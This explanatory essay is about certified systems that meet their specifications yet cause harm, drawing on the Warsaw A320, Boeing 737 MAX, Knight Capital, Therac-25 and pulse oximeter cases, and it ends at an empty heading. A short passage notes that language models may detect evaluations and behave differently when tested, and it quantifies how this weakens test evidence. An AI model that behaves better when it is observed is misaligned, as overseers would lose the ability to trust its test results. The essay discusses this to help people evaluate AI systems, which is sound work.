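# When an AI system meets its certified specification and still causes harm

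## What certification attests, and how a compliant system can do harm

Certification is the formal finding that a product meets stated requirements. A regulator, an outside body or the manufacturer itself may make the finding by comparing the product with a specification, a written statement of what the system must do, under which conditions and to what measured level. Automated systems have met their specifications and still injured people or disrupted markets, because the specifications lacked something that safety in the real setting required. This is called a specification gap. When an injury reveals a gap, engineers, regulators and courts have to work out what the certificate covered, whether to recall the product, how to rewrite the specification, who pays, and how far compliance should protect the developer. The problem is older than machine learning, and a 1993 aircraft accident in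 Warsaw illustrates most of it.

### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and struck an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died and 51 suffered serious injuries. The braking systems worked as designed, and the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) found that three of the main tires had worn treads but that the aircraft was serviceable and its documents were valid.

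An airliner stops using ground spoilers (panels that rise from the wing to cut its lift and put the aircraft's weight on the wheels), thrust reversers (which direct engine thrust forward) and wheel brakes. Spoilers or reversers that deploy fully in flight can cause a crash, so the A320's software kept both locked until sensors indicated a landing. The spoilers would extend only if either the shock absorbers on both main landing-gear legs had compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each leg, or the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers depended on the shock absorbers alone. The wheel brakes had a separate test based on wheel speed. The crew could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers.

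Other pilots had warned of windshear, a sudden change of wind that can reduce an aircraft's lift near the ground, so the crew added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual advised. Peter Ladkin, who annotated *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, explains that if the expected loss of airspeed never comes, the aircraft arrives fast, with its wings still carrying much of its weight, and is hard to stop. The wind had also shifted to a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The pilot banked slightly to the right against the crosswind, and the right landing gear touched first, 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway.

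The left leg did not touch for another nine seconds. Until it did, neither the load condition nor the wheel-speed condition held on both sides, and the spoilers and reversers stayed locked. The pilot tried the wheel brakes straight after the first contact, found they did not work, and asked his colleague for help. When the left leg came down, 1,525 metres along the runway, the spoilers and reversers unlocked. The brakes took about four seconds more because the wheels first had to spin up on a film of water. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

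The aircraft covered 755 metres between the first touch and the second. The commission calculated that, at the average deceleration it achieved, it would have needed about another 310 metres to stop. The distance covered during the delay was large compared with this shortfall, but that does not prove that earlier spoilers would have stopped the aircraft in time, because the tires have little grip while the wing still carries weight. The commission nonetheless put the crew first among the causes, because they had landed with excessive tailwind and speed when they could still have gone around. It put the aircraft's design second, because it had limited what the crew could do, along with missing information in the operating manual about landing distance at higher speeds. The commission asked Airbus to study a way of using spoilers and reversers in an emergency regardless of the software's conditions.

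### When the specification holds and the requirement fails

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two software researchers, gave engineers a precise way to describe such a case in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). Their definitions, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* reproduces for students, separate three kinds of statement. A requirement (R) expresses what people want to be true in the world because of the machine. Domain knowledge, or a domain assumption (K), describes the world as it is whatever the machine does. A specification (S) describes behavior that engineers can build directly into the machine. The three should stand in the relation that *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) gives as

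K, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that one can deduce the statement on its right from those on its left. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997), which uses E instead of K, adds that the deduction must need no further knowledge of the environment. The argument is incomplete if K omits any relevant fact.

Jackson's example is an elevator. The passengers want the car to stop level with the floor, but the control software can only switch a motor and read a sensor. Its success depends on two facts about the shaft. The sensor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. Software that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on therefore leaves the car a quarter of an inch low. If the brake wears and the car coasts 12 inches, the software still cuts the motor at the specified moment, but passengers trip over a step of nearly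 4 inches.

For the spoilers at Warsaw, once the crew had selected them, the statements come to roughly this:

- R: the spoilers unlock when, and only when, the aircraft is on the ground.
- S: the spoilers unlock when, and only when, both shock absorbers have compressed or the wheels on both legs exceed 72 knots.
- K: the aircraft is on the ground when, and only when, one of those two conditions holds.

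If the assumption K holds, the sensor conditions in the specification S are met exactly when the aircraft is on the ground, so software that satisfies S also meets the requirement R. At Warsaw, K was false for nine seconds, and R failed even though the software satisfied S throughout. The software would have passed a test against S, because such a test starts from the sensor signals and doesn't check whether they correctly indicate that the aircraft is on the ground. In Jackson's words, software may satisfy its specification while the results "are not what was intended, and may be disastrous".

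The false assumption that a landed aircraft has its weight on both legs did more damage than the one textbooks usually name. In the textbook account in *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde suggests that the designers implicitly assumed the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway, which is untrue when tires slide on water. That would explain the late wheel brakes, but not the reversers, which did not depend on wheel speed. For the spoilers, wheel speed was only an alternative condition.

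The phrase "on the ground" is also hard to apply. Jackson warns against building a specification on everyday words whose application is doubtful, and asks whether a canceled flight is still a flight. An aircraft that has touched down on one landing-gear leg at 150 knots, with its wings still generating lift, is a similar borderline case. If its pilot decides to climb away again, raised spoilers could kill everyone on board. The designers therefore had a reason for their caution, and simply unlocking everything at the first touch would not repair S.

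### Five kinds of gap

Jackson lists several ways requirements go wrong: engineers fail to identify the true requirement, state it obscurely, or reason badly about the environment. Sorting failures by which part of K, S ⊢ R has failed, and for whom, suits certified products better.

- A missing requirement: people need something from the system that nobody wrote into R, so S is silent about it and no test looks for it.
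- Two requirements ranked wrongly: R contains both, but S gives way on the one that matters more in the circumstances, as when a lock against deployment in flight also prevents braking on the runway.
- A false assumption about the world or its users: K describes conditions, equipment or habits that differ from the real ones.
- An acceptance measure that hides a badly served group: the number a system must reach to pass, often an average, can look good while the system fails some people, as happened with pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin.
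- Separately compliant systems that interact badly: each satisfies its own S, but K for each leaves out how the others will behave, a pattern that recurs in the 2010 Flash Crash of the US stock market.

The Warsaw accident fits more than one of these headings. The false assumption was about the pilots as well as the landing gear. Airbus allowed an extra 15 knots in windshear in its manual, and in commenting on the accident it warned against keeping the extra speed until touchdown. In its own manual, Lufthansa allowed 20 knots and told pilots to hold it until the flare, just before the wheels touch. Airbus could fairly say the aircraft had landed outside its approved operating conditions, since the tailwind exceeded the limit. That is a good argument about blame but a weaker one about safety, because pilots do misjudge winds, and a designer who knows this has to include it in K.

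### What each route to approval attests

Whether a certificate covers any of these gaps depends on how the maker obtained it.

Under a 1966 statute, car makers in the United States certify for themselves that each vehicle meets every applicable federal motor vehicle safety standard. They need no prior approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which may buy cars afterwards and test them. The certification doesn't cover functions that no standard governs, and a buyer can't tell from the label which functions those are.

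Many moderate-risk medical devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance. The maker must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use, and its technology must either be the same or differ in ways that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the technology differs, the maker must also provide data showing that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Clearance therefore attests that a device is comparable to its predicate. The predicate may have been cleared the same way, so a shortcoming in a decades-old device can persist through a series of successors, each substantially equivalent to the one before.

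European Union law relies more on third-party conformity assessment. For many higher-risk products, the maker must hire a notified body, an organization that a member state has designated to assess conformity, to examine the technical file, the maker's quality system and sometimes samples of the product. The legal requirements are broad. A medical device, for example, must be safe and perform as intended. Harmonised standards, which the European standards organizations draft at the Commission's request, supply the technical detail. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it is presumed to conform with the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority can rebut this presumption by showing that the product does not meet them.

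In Zave and Jackson's terms, the broad legal requirement corresponds to R and the harmonised standard to S. The presumption lets makers and authorities proceed as though someone had proved that meeting the standard satisfies the requirement. This is sensible, since nobody could redo that proof for every thermometer. But when a standard rests on a false assumption about patients, every product that follows it has the same gap and is still presumed to meet the requirement. An outside examiner is independent and will catch makers who cut corners, but an examiner who works from the standard will tend to miss the same problems it does. Aviation authorities had approved the A320's type, a stricter process than any of these routes, and the assumption about its landing gear still went uncorrected.

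### Hazards that arise without a fault

The automotive standard ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality", published in 2022, covers harm from a system in which nothing has malfunctioned. An older functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a failed sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448 defines safety of the intended functionality as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards due to functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency can lie in the specification, which may be incomplete or wrong, or in performance, as when a camera cannot detect a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse by drivers. A triggering condition is the circumstance that causes an insufficiency to produce dangerous behavior; at Warsaw it would have been the light, one-sided touchdown.

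ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. For known hazardous scenarios, the engineers redesign the system or restrict where it may operate. They search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road testing until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard largely lets the manufacturer decide how much risk is acceptable. A company can document how hard it searched, but it cannot demonstrate that no unknown hazardous scenario remains, so conformity is better evidence that the company was diligent than that the system is safe.

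### How often the requirements are to blame

Nancy Leveson, an MIT aeronautics professor who has studied software accidents for decades, wrote in her column *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?* that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". In her account, a controller, human or automatic, acts on a model of the thing it controls, and accidents often follow when that model is wrong. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, a set of slides that draws on her work, lists the errors that can result: the controller fails to give a necessary command, gives an unsafe one, gives a safe one too early or too late, or stops a control action too soon or continues it too long. At Warsaw, the A320's software acted as though the aircraft were still flying, and so released the spoilers too late.

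Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* (2004), which examines five accidents between 1996 and 2000, provides part of the evidence. Some of the accidents fit her claim very well. The Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software from Ariane 4, whose designers had rightly assumed lower horizontal speeds, and Ariane 5's higher speed caused an overflow. The Mars Polar Lander had the opposite fault to the aircraft at Warsaw. According to NASA's investigators, its software most probably mistook the jolt of the unfolding legs for a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Engineers had foreseen such jolts, but nobody had written the precaution into the software's requirements.

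Other cases in the same study fit less well. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost after a ground program supplied thrust data in pound-force seconds when the interface specification required newton-seconds, so the program was plainly noncompliant. A Milstar satellite ended up in a useless orbit because someone misplaced the decimal point when typing a constant. Leveson traces the five accidents to complacency about software risk, diffuse responsibility, poor communication and inadequate engineering.

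Lutz's *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (1993) covers 87 safety-related software errors from the Voyager spacecraft and 122 from Galileo. They arose most often from differences between the documented requirements and what the system needed to work, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the spacecraft. Engineers caught these errors in testing, on two projects at one laboratory, so they don't show what share of accidents in service comes from requirements errors. Engineers sometimes put that share at 90 percent or more, but the figure is closer to hearsay than to a measurement.

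"Virtually all" is therefore stronger than the published counts can support. One counterexample is the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, whose massive overdoses Jackson attributes to fairly simple programming errors. Still, Leveson is likely to be roughly right about heavily certified products, because testing compares a product with S, which removes departures from S but leaves mistakes in S. The more thorough the testing, the larger the share of the remaining accidents that will come from the specification.

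### Why learned systems sharpen the problem

All of this assumes that S exists as a set of written statements. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, applies this assumption most strictly. Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that, for the most critical software, engineers must trace every requirement forward to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Code that traces to no requirement counts against the applicant even if it works perfectly.

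A machine-learned component has no code of that kind to trace. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines such a model as a mapping f: X → Y, from inputs to outputs, which a learning algorithm constructs from examples. To build a pedestrian detector, engineers collect labeled images, train a network on them and set a score it must reach on a test set. They don't write down what a pedestrian looks like, so the data and the score together take the place of S. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, in a report that Zietsman quotes, concluded that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". Once training has stopped, the model still gives the same output every time it receives the same input, but no document states what the output will be for an input nobody has tried.

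The acceptance measure then matters far more than it does for a hand-written program. Suppose a detector must find 98 percent of the pedestrians in 10,000 test images, of which 300 show children. It could still pass if it missed 150 of the children, or half of them, and 50 of the adults, or about one in 200. K also includes the assumption that the test images resemble the street, which often nobody has written down.

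In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) searched for circumstances that break Zave and Jackson's relation. They put an automated braking system into a driving simulator and used an evolutionary algorithm to vary the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of crossing. The car failed to brake properly in scenarios with children, who appear small to the camera, with pedestrians crossing from left to right, and with bad weather. Someone might have anticipated the problems with children and weather, but it is hard to imagine anyone writing a specification mentioning or ruling out a weakness that depends on which way a pedestrian is walking.

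After such a discovery, Bennaceur and colleagues explain, developers can change the system, refine the requirement, or state more exactly the conditions under which the system is supposed to work. They put extreme fog in the last category, because the developers had not defined those conditions properly. Excluding fog immediately makes the system compliant again, but it protects a pedestrian only if something then keeps the car from driving itself in fog. The researchers do not claim to find every failure, since their search covers only the circumstances that somebody has thought to vary.

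Certifiers of IT security have run into the same difficulty. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, an examiner can check a conventional product against a list of claims one by one. *SoK* (2026), a study of how those evaluations fail, notes that a learned component has no such list, that its version changes whenever its weights do, and that people discover its characteristic failures rather than specify them. It is still unclear what a security requirement for a classifier should assert and how an examiner would test it.

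## Establishing which specification applied and whether the system met it

After an accident, a manufacturer may announce within days that its product met every applicable standard. Nobody can judge that claim without knowing which standards applied, to which version of the product, and who checked. An investigator can find this out in five steps, taken in order because the first two preserve evidence that the other three need.

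### From the accident to a finding

The investigator starts by identifying which version of the software was running at the time of the harm. Approval covers a particular version, but makers send out updates overnight, and one fleet can run several versions at once. The investigator has to copy the software from the unit involved, along with its settings and the trained weights of any machine-learned component. Anyone who tests the maker's current release instead may clear a version that was not in use that day.

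The next step is to secure the logs before anyone restarts, repairs or updates the system. Aviation protocol calls for sealing an aircraft's maintenance records immediately after a crash. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a study of the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, reports a whistleblower's allegation that Ethiopian Airlines staff opened the aircraft's records the day after it crashed. Nobody has established whether they changed anything. After the Lion Air crash, investigators rejected a mechanic's photographs of a sensor repair because they showed a different airplane.

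The third step is to list every layer of specification: the law and regulations, the technical standards and official guidance, the design that the regulator approved, the maker's own requirements, and the instructions for use. Each entry needs a date, because a product may lawfully follow an old edition. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign authorities, found that some of the rules the aircraft had to meet dated from 1967, when the FAA certified the first 737, and others from decades later. The list should also record who found the product compliant with each entry, and on what evidence.

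The investigator then compares the event with the system's approved operating conditions, meaning the places, users, inputs and circumstances it was approved for. The investigator relies on documents from before the accident, since the maker has an interest in reading the limits narrowly afterwards. If the event fell outside the limits, as the tailwind at Warsaw did, the investigator can also ask how often users had used the system outside them without harm, and whether the maker knew.

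The investigator can then test the claims of compliance, one requirement at a time. For each, the investigator finds the evidence the regulator accepted, repeats the test on the preserved version of the system, and runs it again under the accident conditions. The investigator then assigns the requirement one of four findings.

- Noncompliant: the requirement applied and the system did not meet it.
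- Compliant: the requirement applied, the system met it, and the harm happened anyway.
- Used outside approved conditions: the system might have met the requirement where it was supposed to operate, but someone was using it elsewhere or differently.
- No requirement applied: nobody had written one for the function that failed.

Each of these findings applies to a single requirement rather than to the whole product, so one accident can produce several. A breach also does not necessarily explain the harm. A company can break a record-keeping rule and injure someone through a flaw that no rule covers, in which case fixing the records would not prevent another such injury.

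### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on board the two aircraft died.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted in a different position, which changed how it handled in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) grew too large, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer at the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one. On both flights that sensor's reading was false, so MCAS pushed the nose down when it should not have. It did so more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight, while the pilots fought it, and four times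 on the Ethiopian one. In a later review, the FAA (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor as its first safety issue and the repeated commands as its second.

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. After flight tests revealed unacceptable behavior near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS in March 2016 to address it, giving the software more power over the stabilizer. Boeing had finished its analysis of single and multiple failures before this change and did not repeat the analysis afterward. It had also identified false sensor data as a possible failure but left it out of the analysis "per Engineering judgment". The chief project engineer, who approved the design, later told the House Committee's staff that he had not known MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

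Boeing relied on the pilots to catch such a failure. It assumed that they would treat an unwanted activation as a runaway stabilizer, an emergency they knew, and would respond within four seconds. The figure came from FAA guidance for test flights, which often allows one second to recognize a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so the expected movement was

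0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

which a pilot should be able to overcome. A ten-second delay would more than double it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the guidance. The three seconds went back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly, and in a NASA study airline pilots took substantially longer even with events they expected. In the notation K, S ⊢ R, the four seconds were part of K, the assumptions about the world, and for these crews they were false.

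In simulator sessions in 2012, one Boeing pilot dealt with the fault in about four seconds, but another took more than ten and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House Committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA, but accepted that no rule required Boeing to do so. The simulator sessions were also easier than the accident flights, where the faulty sensor set off several other warnings at once. Boeing had never evaluated how that combination would affect a crew.

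The FAA might have caught the problem if it had looked at MCAS closely. US law allows it to delegate findings of compliance to a manufacturer's employees, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review accepts delegation as common practice worldwide and safe enough if the regulator stays involved. But the FAA delegated a high percentage of the findings and knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently, partly because of Boeing. In 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact", and a Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed. Hours after approving the 2016 extension, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who consented did not know about the extension. In a January 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted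 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted the one who stood trial.

The committee's Democratic majority staff nonetheless wrote that "a compliant airplane suffered from two deadly crashes in less than five months", and called this clear evidence of a flawed regulatory system. They took the word "compliant" from Boeing and the FAA, which were both judging their own work. In December 2018 Boeing told the FAA that its review of MCAS had found gaps in the analysis but no violation. In a February 2019 draft that it never completed, the FAA also found no noncompliance.

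The international experts were less sure. They agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules in treating the aircraft as a variant of the old 737 rather than a new type. But the certification documents were so fragmented that the experts could not easily tell whether Boeing had fully demonstrated compliance. They asked the FAA to look again at three regulations, on stall demonstrations, flight guidance and the flight manual. Boeing had never assessed MCAS under a fourth regulation, which requires that crews be able to use flight deck equipment safely.

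Some objections concerned Boeing's arithmetic. To test how the aircraft behaved with a badly set stabilizer, Boeing assumed that the stabilizer would move for three seconds at 0.2 degrees per second, or 0.6 degrees. MCAS would have moved it 0.81 degrees in that time. Boeing also had to show that the probability of a hazardous MCAS failure was below one in 10 million. It multiplied the probability of the failure by one in 1,000, the probability that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range, so the system's own failure probability only had to be below one in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation.

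The aircraft clearly failed to comply at two other layers, the approved design and Boeing's internal requirements. The approved design included an alert to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but it did not work on more than 80 percent of the aircraft. The FAA's acting head told the committee that safety regulations did not require the alert, but that once it was part of the approved design, it had to work on every aircraft. Boeing's internal requirements stated that MCAS must not interfere with recovery from a dive, but it did. "Compliant" is therefore fair if it means that none of Boeing, the FAA and the international experts established a breach of the safety regulations that explains the crashes, but it is too generous as a description of the whole aircraft.

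### Knight Capital and Therac-25

Two other well-known software failures resemble the 737 MAX at first sight, but an investigator who followed the same steps would file them differently.

Knight Capital was a US broker whose automated router, SMARS, split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to stock exchanges. In July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it, and in 2005 had moved the counter that stopped it when an order was complete. On 1 August 2012, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg, which could no longer detect when to stop. It produced more than 4 million trades from 212 parent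 orders in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

The case also shows why investigators should establish the software version first. While the market was open, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that had been running correctly, which left the old code active on all eight and made things worse. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 automated emails that pointed to the problem, with the error "Power Peg disabled", but they weren't set up as alerts and nobody acted on them.

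Knight Capital breached a rule that already covered this kind of failure. Since 2011, the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) market access rule had required brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to stop erroneous orders and to keep the firm within preset capital limits. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) found that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight paid $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

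The line between a breach of a rule and a gap in it depends partly on how broadly the regulator writes. Had this rule merely listed the controls that Knight already had, the same event would have counted as a compliant failure. There is some merit to the objection that a rule worded so broadly turns any large loss into a violation in hindsight, but the SEC could point to specific missing precautions, including a second person to check the installation. Knight had concluded from its own compliance review that it satisfied the rule, but the review largely confirmed that existing controls worked and did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive's certificate also fell short on a close reading, because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply, when the rule required a statement that its controls did comply.

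The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes two of the accidents, in which an experienced operator selected the wrong type of beam and corrected the entry within about eight seconds. The software did not properly register a change made that quickly, though a slower correction would not have triggered the fault.

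Despite this coding error, the right finding for the software is the fourth, that no adequate requirement applied, rather than noncompliance. *Therac-25 software development and design*, a companion text to their article, reports that the maker produced very little software documentation, and that in 1986 a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration complained of an apparent lack of software specifications and of a test plan. The maker's quality manager told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, then explained under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. The code would have failed any sensible specification, since one would have ruled out the overdoses, but nobody had written one that a tester could apply. The finding is provisional because, as Leveson points out in *Medical Devices*, no authority ever officially investigated the accidents, so information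 about how the maker developed the software remains partial.

### How little a pass can prove

A finding of "compliant" often rests on a series of tests without a failure, and it is easy to read too much into one. Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of its uses, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set that chance to 5 percent:

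(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes every test, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about three divided by the number of tests, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.3 percent, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. A system with that failure rate would still pass all 1,000 tests about one time in 20, so the tests alone cannot rule it out, though the true rate may be far lower or even zero.

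The same rule works for hours of operation. If Therac-25's 2,700 hours had been proper testing without a single failure, they would still have been consistent with a rate as high as one failure every 900 hours. The limit for a hazardous failure in an airliner is one per 10 million flight hours, and to show by testing that a system meets it, a manufacturer would need 30 million failure-free hours, or more than 3,400 years of continuous flight. Nobody can run such a test, so manufacturers calculate the figure from the reliability of the parts and from assumptions about how people respond. A mistake such as the four-second assumption can make the result wrong by a large factor without any test revealing it.

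A failed test is more informative than a passed one. Boeing tested two pilots in a simulator, too few to show how often crews would respond late. One of the two did, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate of about 1 to 99 percent. But that late response, by a professional test pilot, was enough to show that Boeing could not count on every crew to act within four seconds.

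The bound also depends on the tests resembling real use. If a maker tests a pulse oximeter mostly on one group of patients, the result may not hold for another. Running the same easy scenario a thousand times adds little evidence beyond the first run. The evidence also doesn't automatically carry over to a new version of the software, which is another reason to establish which version was in use before relying on the maker's tests.

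### When a system recognizes the test

A test does not show how a system behaves in use if the system behaves differently when someone is testing it. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in nearly half a million Volkswagen diesel cars could detect an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the full pollution controls during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

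The cars had passed the laboratory test and would have passed it again however often it was repeated. They were still noncompliant, because US law separately prohibits such software as a "defeat device". An investigator who had listed only the emissions limit and the official test would have wrongly found the cars compliant.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognize emissions tests, so investigators could look for that function in the code. A large language model may develop a similar ability during training without anyone intending it, and no line of code would reveal it. Developers have reported signs that some of their models can detect when they are being evaluated. These signs make a clean test record harder to interpret, though they don't prove that a model behaves better in tests than in use.

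The rule of three gives an idea of how much harder. Suppose a model recognizes 900 of 1,000 tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 100 tests provide evidence about its ordinary behavior, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.3 percent to 3 percent. If it recognizes all 1,000, the tests set no bound on how often it fails in use. An investigator then needs logs from real use, or tests that the model cannot distinguish from real use, as the equivalent of the West Virginia road trips.

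## Medical devices: an accuracy standard that passed devices which failed some patients

A product can do better in a test than in use without detecting that it is being tested. If testers combine everyone's results into one number, it can pass while serving a minority badly. Pulse oximeters, fingertip clips that estimate blood oxygen, passed such a test for years. Many gave higher readings to patients with darker skin than to other patients with the same oxygen level. This mattered most during the Covid-19 pandemic, when hospitals and households used oximeters to decide who needed treatment and a falsely high reading could delay it.

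### From light to a percentage

Hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs light differently when it is carrying oxygen. An oximeter shines red light (660 nanometres) and infrared light (940 nanometres) through the finger, and a sensor measures how much comes out. Skin, bone and veins absorb a fairly steady amount. The arteries swell with each heartbeat and absorb more, so the part of the signal that pulses comes from arterial blood. The device measures the strength of the pulse relative to the steady signal at each wavelength. It then divides one result by the other and uses a table to convert this ratio to oxygen saturation, the percentage of hemoglobin carrying oxygen. Makers build the table from calibration data, according to *Pulse Oximeters* (Lee, Quinn and Patel), a set of slides that FDA staff presented to an advisory panel in 2024.

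Like a machine-learned model, the table is derived from examples, and it may be wrong for people who differ from those who supplied them. The calculation is meant to cancel out the skin's steady absorption of light, but it does not always do so. Melanin, the pigment in skin, can reduce the light reaching the sensor by up to about 70 percent and may change the light's path. In FDA simulations, high melanin content accounted for an error of about one to two percentage points when true saturation was between 85 and 90 percent.

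To test an oximeter, researchers compare its reading (SpO2) with the saturation that a laboratory instrument measures in blood from an artery (SaO2). Healthy volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen until their saturation has fallen in steps from nearly 100 percent to about 70, and the researchers take blood at each step. The acceptance measure is the root mean square error, or ARMS:

ARMS = √(Σ(SpO2 − SaO2)² / n)

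Here n is the number of paired measurements. Squaring stops high and low errors from canceling out and gives extra weight to large ones. ARMS combines two kinds of error:

ARMS² = bias² + SD²

The bias is the average error, and the SD, or standard deviation, measures how widely the errors scatter around that average. An oximeter that always reads three points high has the same ARMS as one that is right on average but has an SD of three points. The difference matters to patients because a nurse can reduce the effect of scatter by taking several readings, but this doesn't reduce bias, which shifts every reading in the same direction.

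The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set the limit for ARMS at 4 percent in the 2017 edition of its oximeter standard. The FDA's 2013 guidance for makers seeking 510(k) clearance recommended 3 percent for sensors that shine light through the finger and 3.5 percent for those that measure reflected light. If the errors follow a bell curve and the bias is small, an ARMS of 3 means about two-thirds of readings are within 3 points of the truth and about 95 percent are within 6. A reading of 94 could therefore come from a patient whose saturation is 88.

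The FDA recommended at least 10 healthy participants and 200 pairs of measurements. It also recommended that at least two participants, or 15 percent of the total if that was more, be "darkly pigmented". But their measurements went into the same average as everyone else's, and the maker didn't have to show separately that the device was accurate for them.

### How much an average can hide

Suppose an oximeter has no bias for 85 percent of participants but reads 3 points high, on average, for the other 15 percent. The random error (SD) is 2 points in both groups, and each participant contributes the same number of measurements.

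- Larger group: ARMS² = 0² + 2² = 4, so ARMS = 2.
- Smaller group: ARMS² = 3² + 2² = 13, so ARMS ≈ 3.6.
- Everyone together: ARMS² = 0.85 × 4 + 0.15 × 13 = 5.35, so ARMS ≈ 2.3.

The device comfortably meets the FDA's limit of 3, but it would fail if the maker tested it only on the smaller group. It would meet ISO's limit of 4 in either group.

The bias could be much larger before the device failed. If b is the bias in the smaller group, the device reaches the FDA's limit when

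4 + 0.15b² = 9

which gives a bias of about 5.8 points. Under ISO's limit it could reach 8.9. Oddly, a more precise device has more room to be wrong about a minority. With a random error of 1 point instead of 2, the bias could reach 7.3 points before the device exceeded the FDA's limit.

Even the 3-point bias has a large effect on decisions. Suppose a doctor gives oxygen whenever the reading is 92 or lower, and a patient's true saturation is 88. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, an unbiased oximeter will read above 92 about 2 percent of the time, and one that reads 3 points too high on average will do so about 31 percent of the time.

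Elsewhere in the FDA's 2024 slides, Kumudhini Hendrix, a medical officer at the agency, lists most of these weaknesses in its recommendations: few participants, one pooled estimate, no analysis at the thresholds where doctors act, and too little data to detect a difference between groups. Hendrix also lists the subjective assessment of skin color, which undermines even the low minimum of two darkly pigmented participants. *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia*, a laboratory study of 34 healthy people, compared a common color scale with an optical instrument and found that people using the scale often classed participants as darkly pigmented when the instrument did not.

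### What happened to patients

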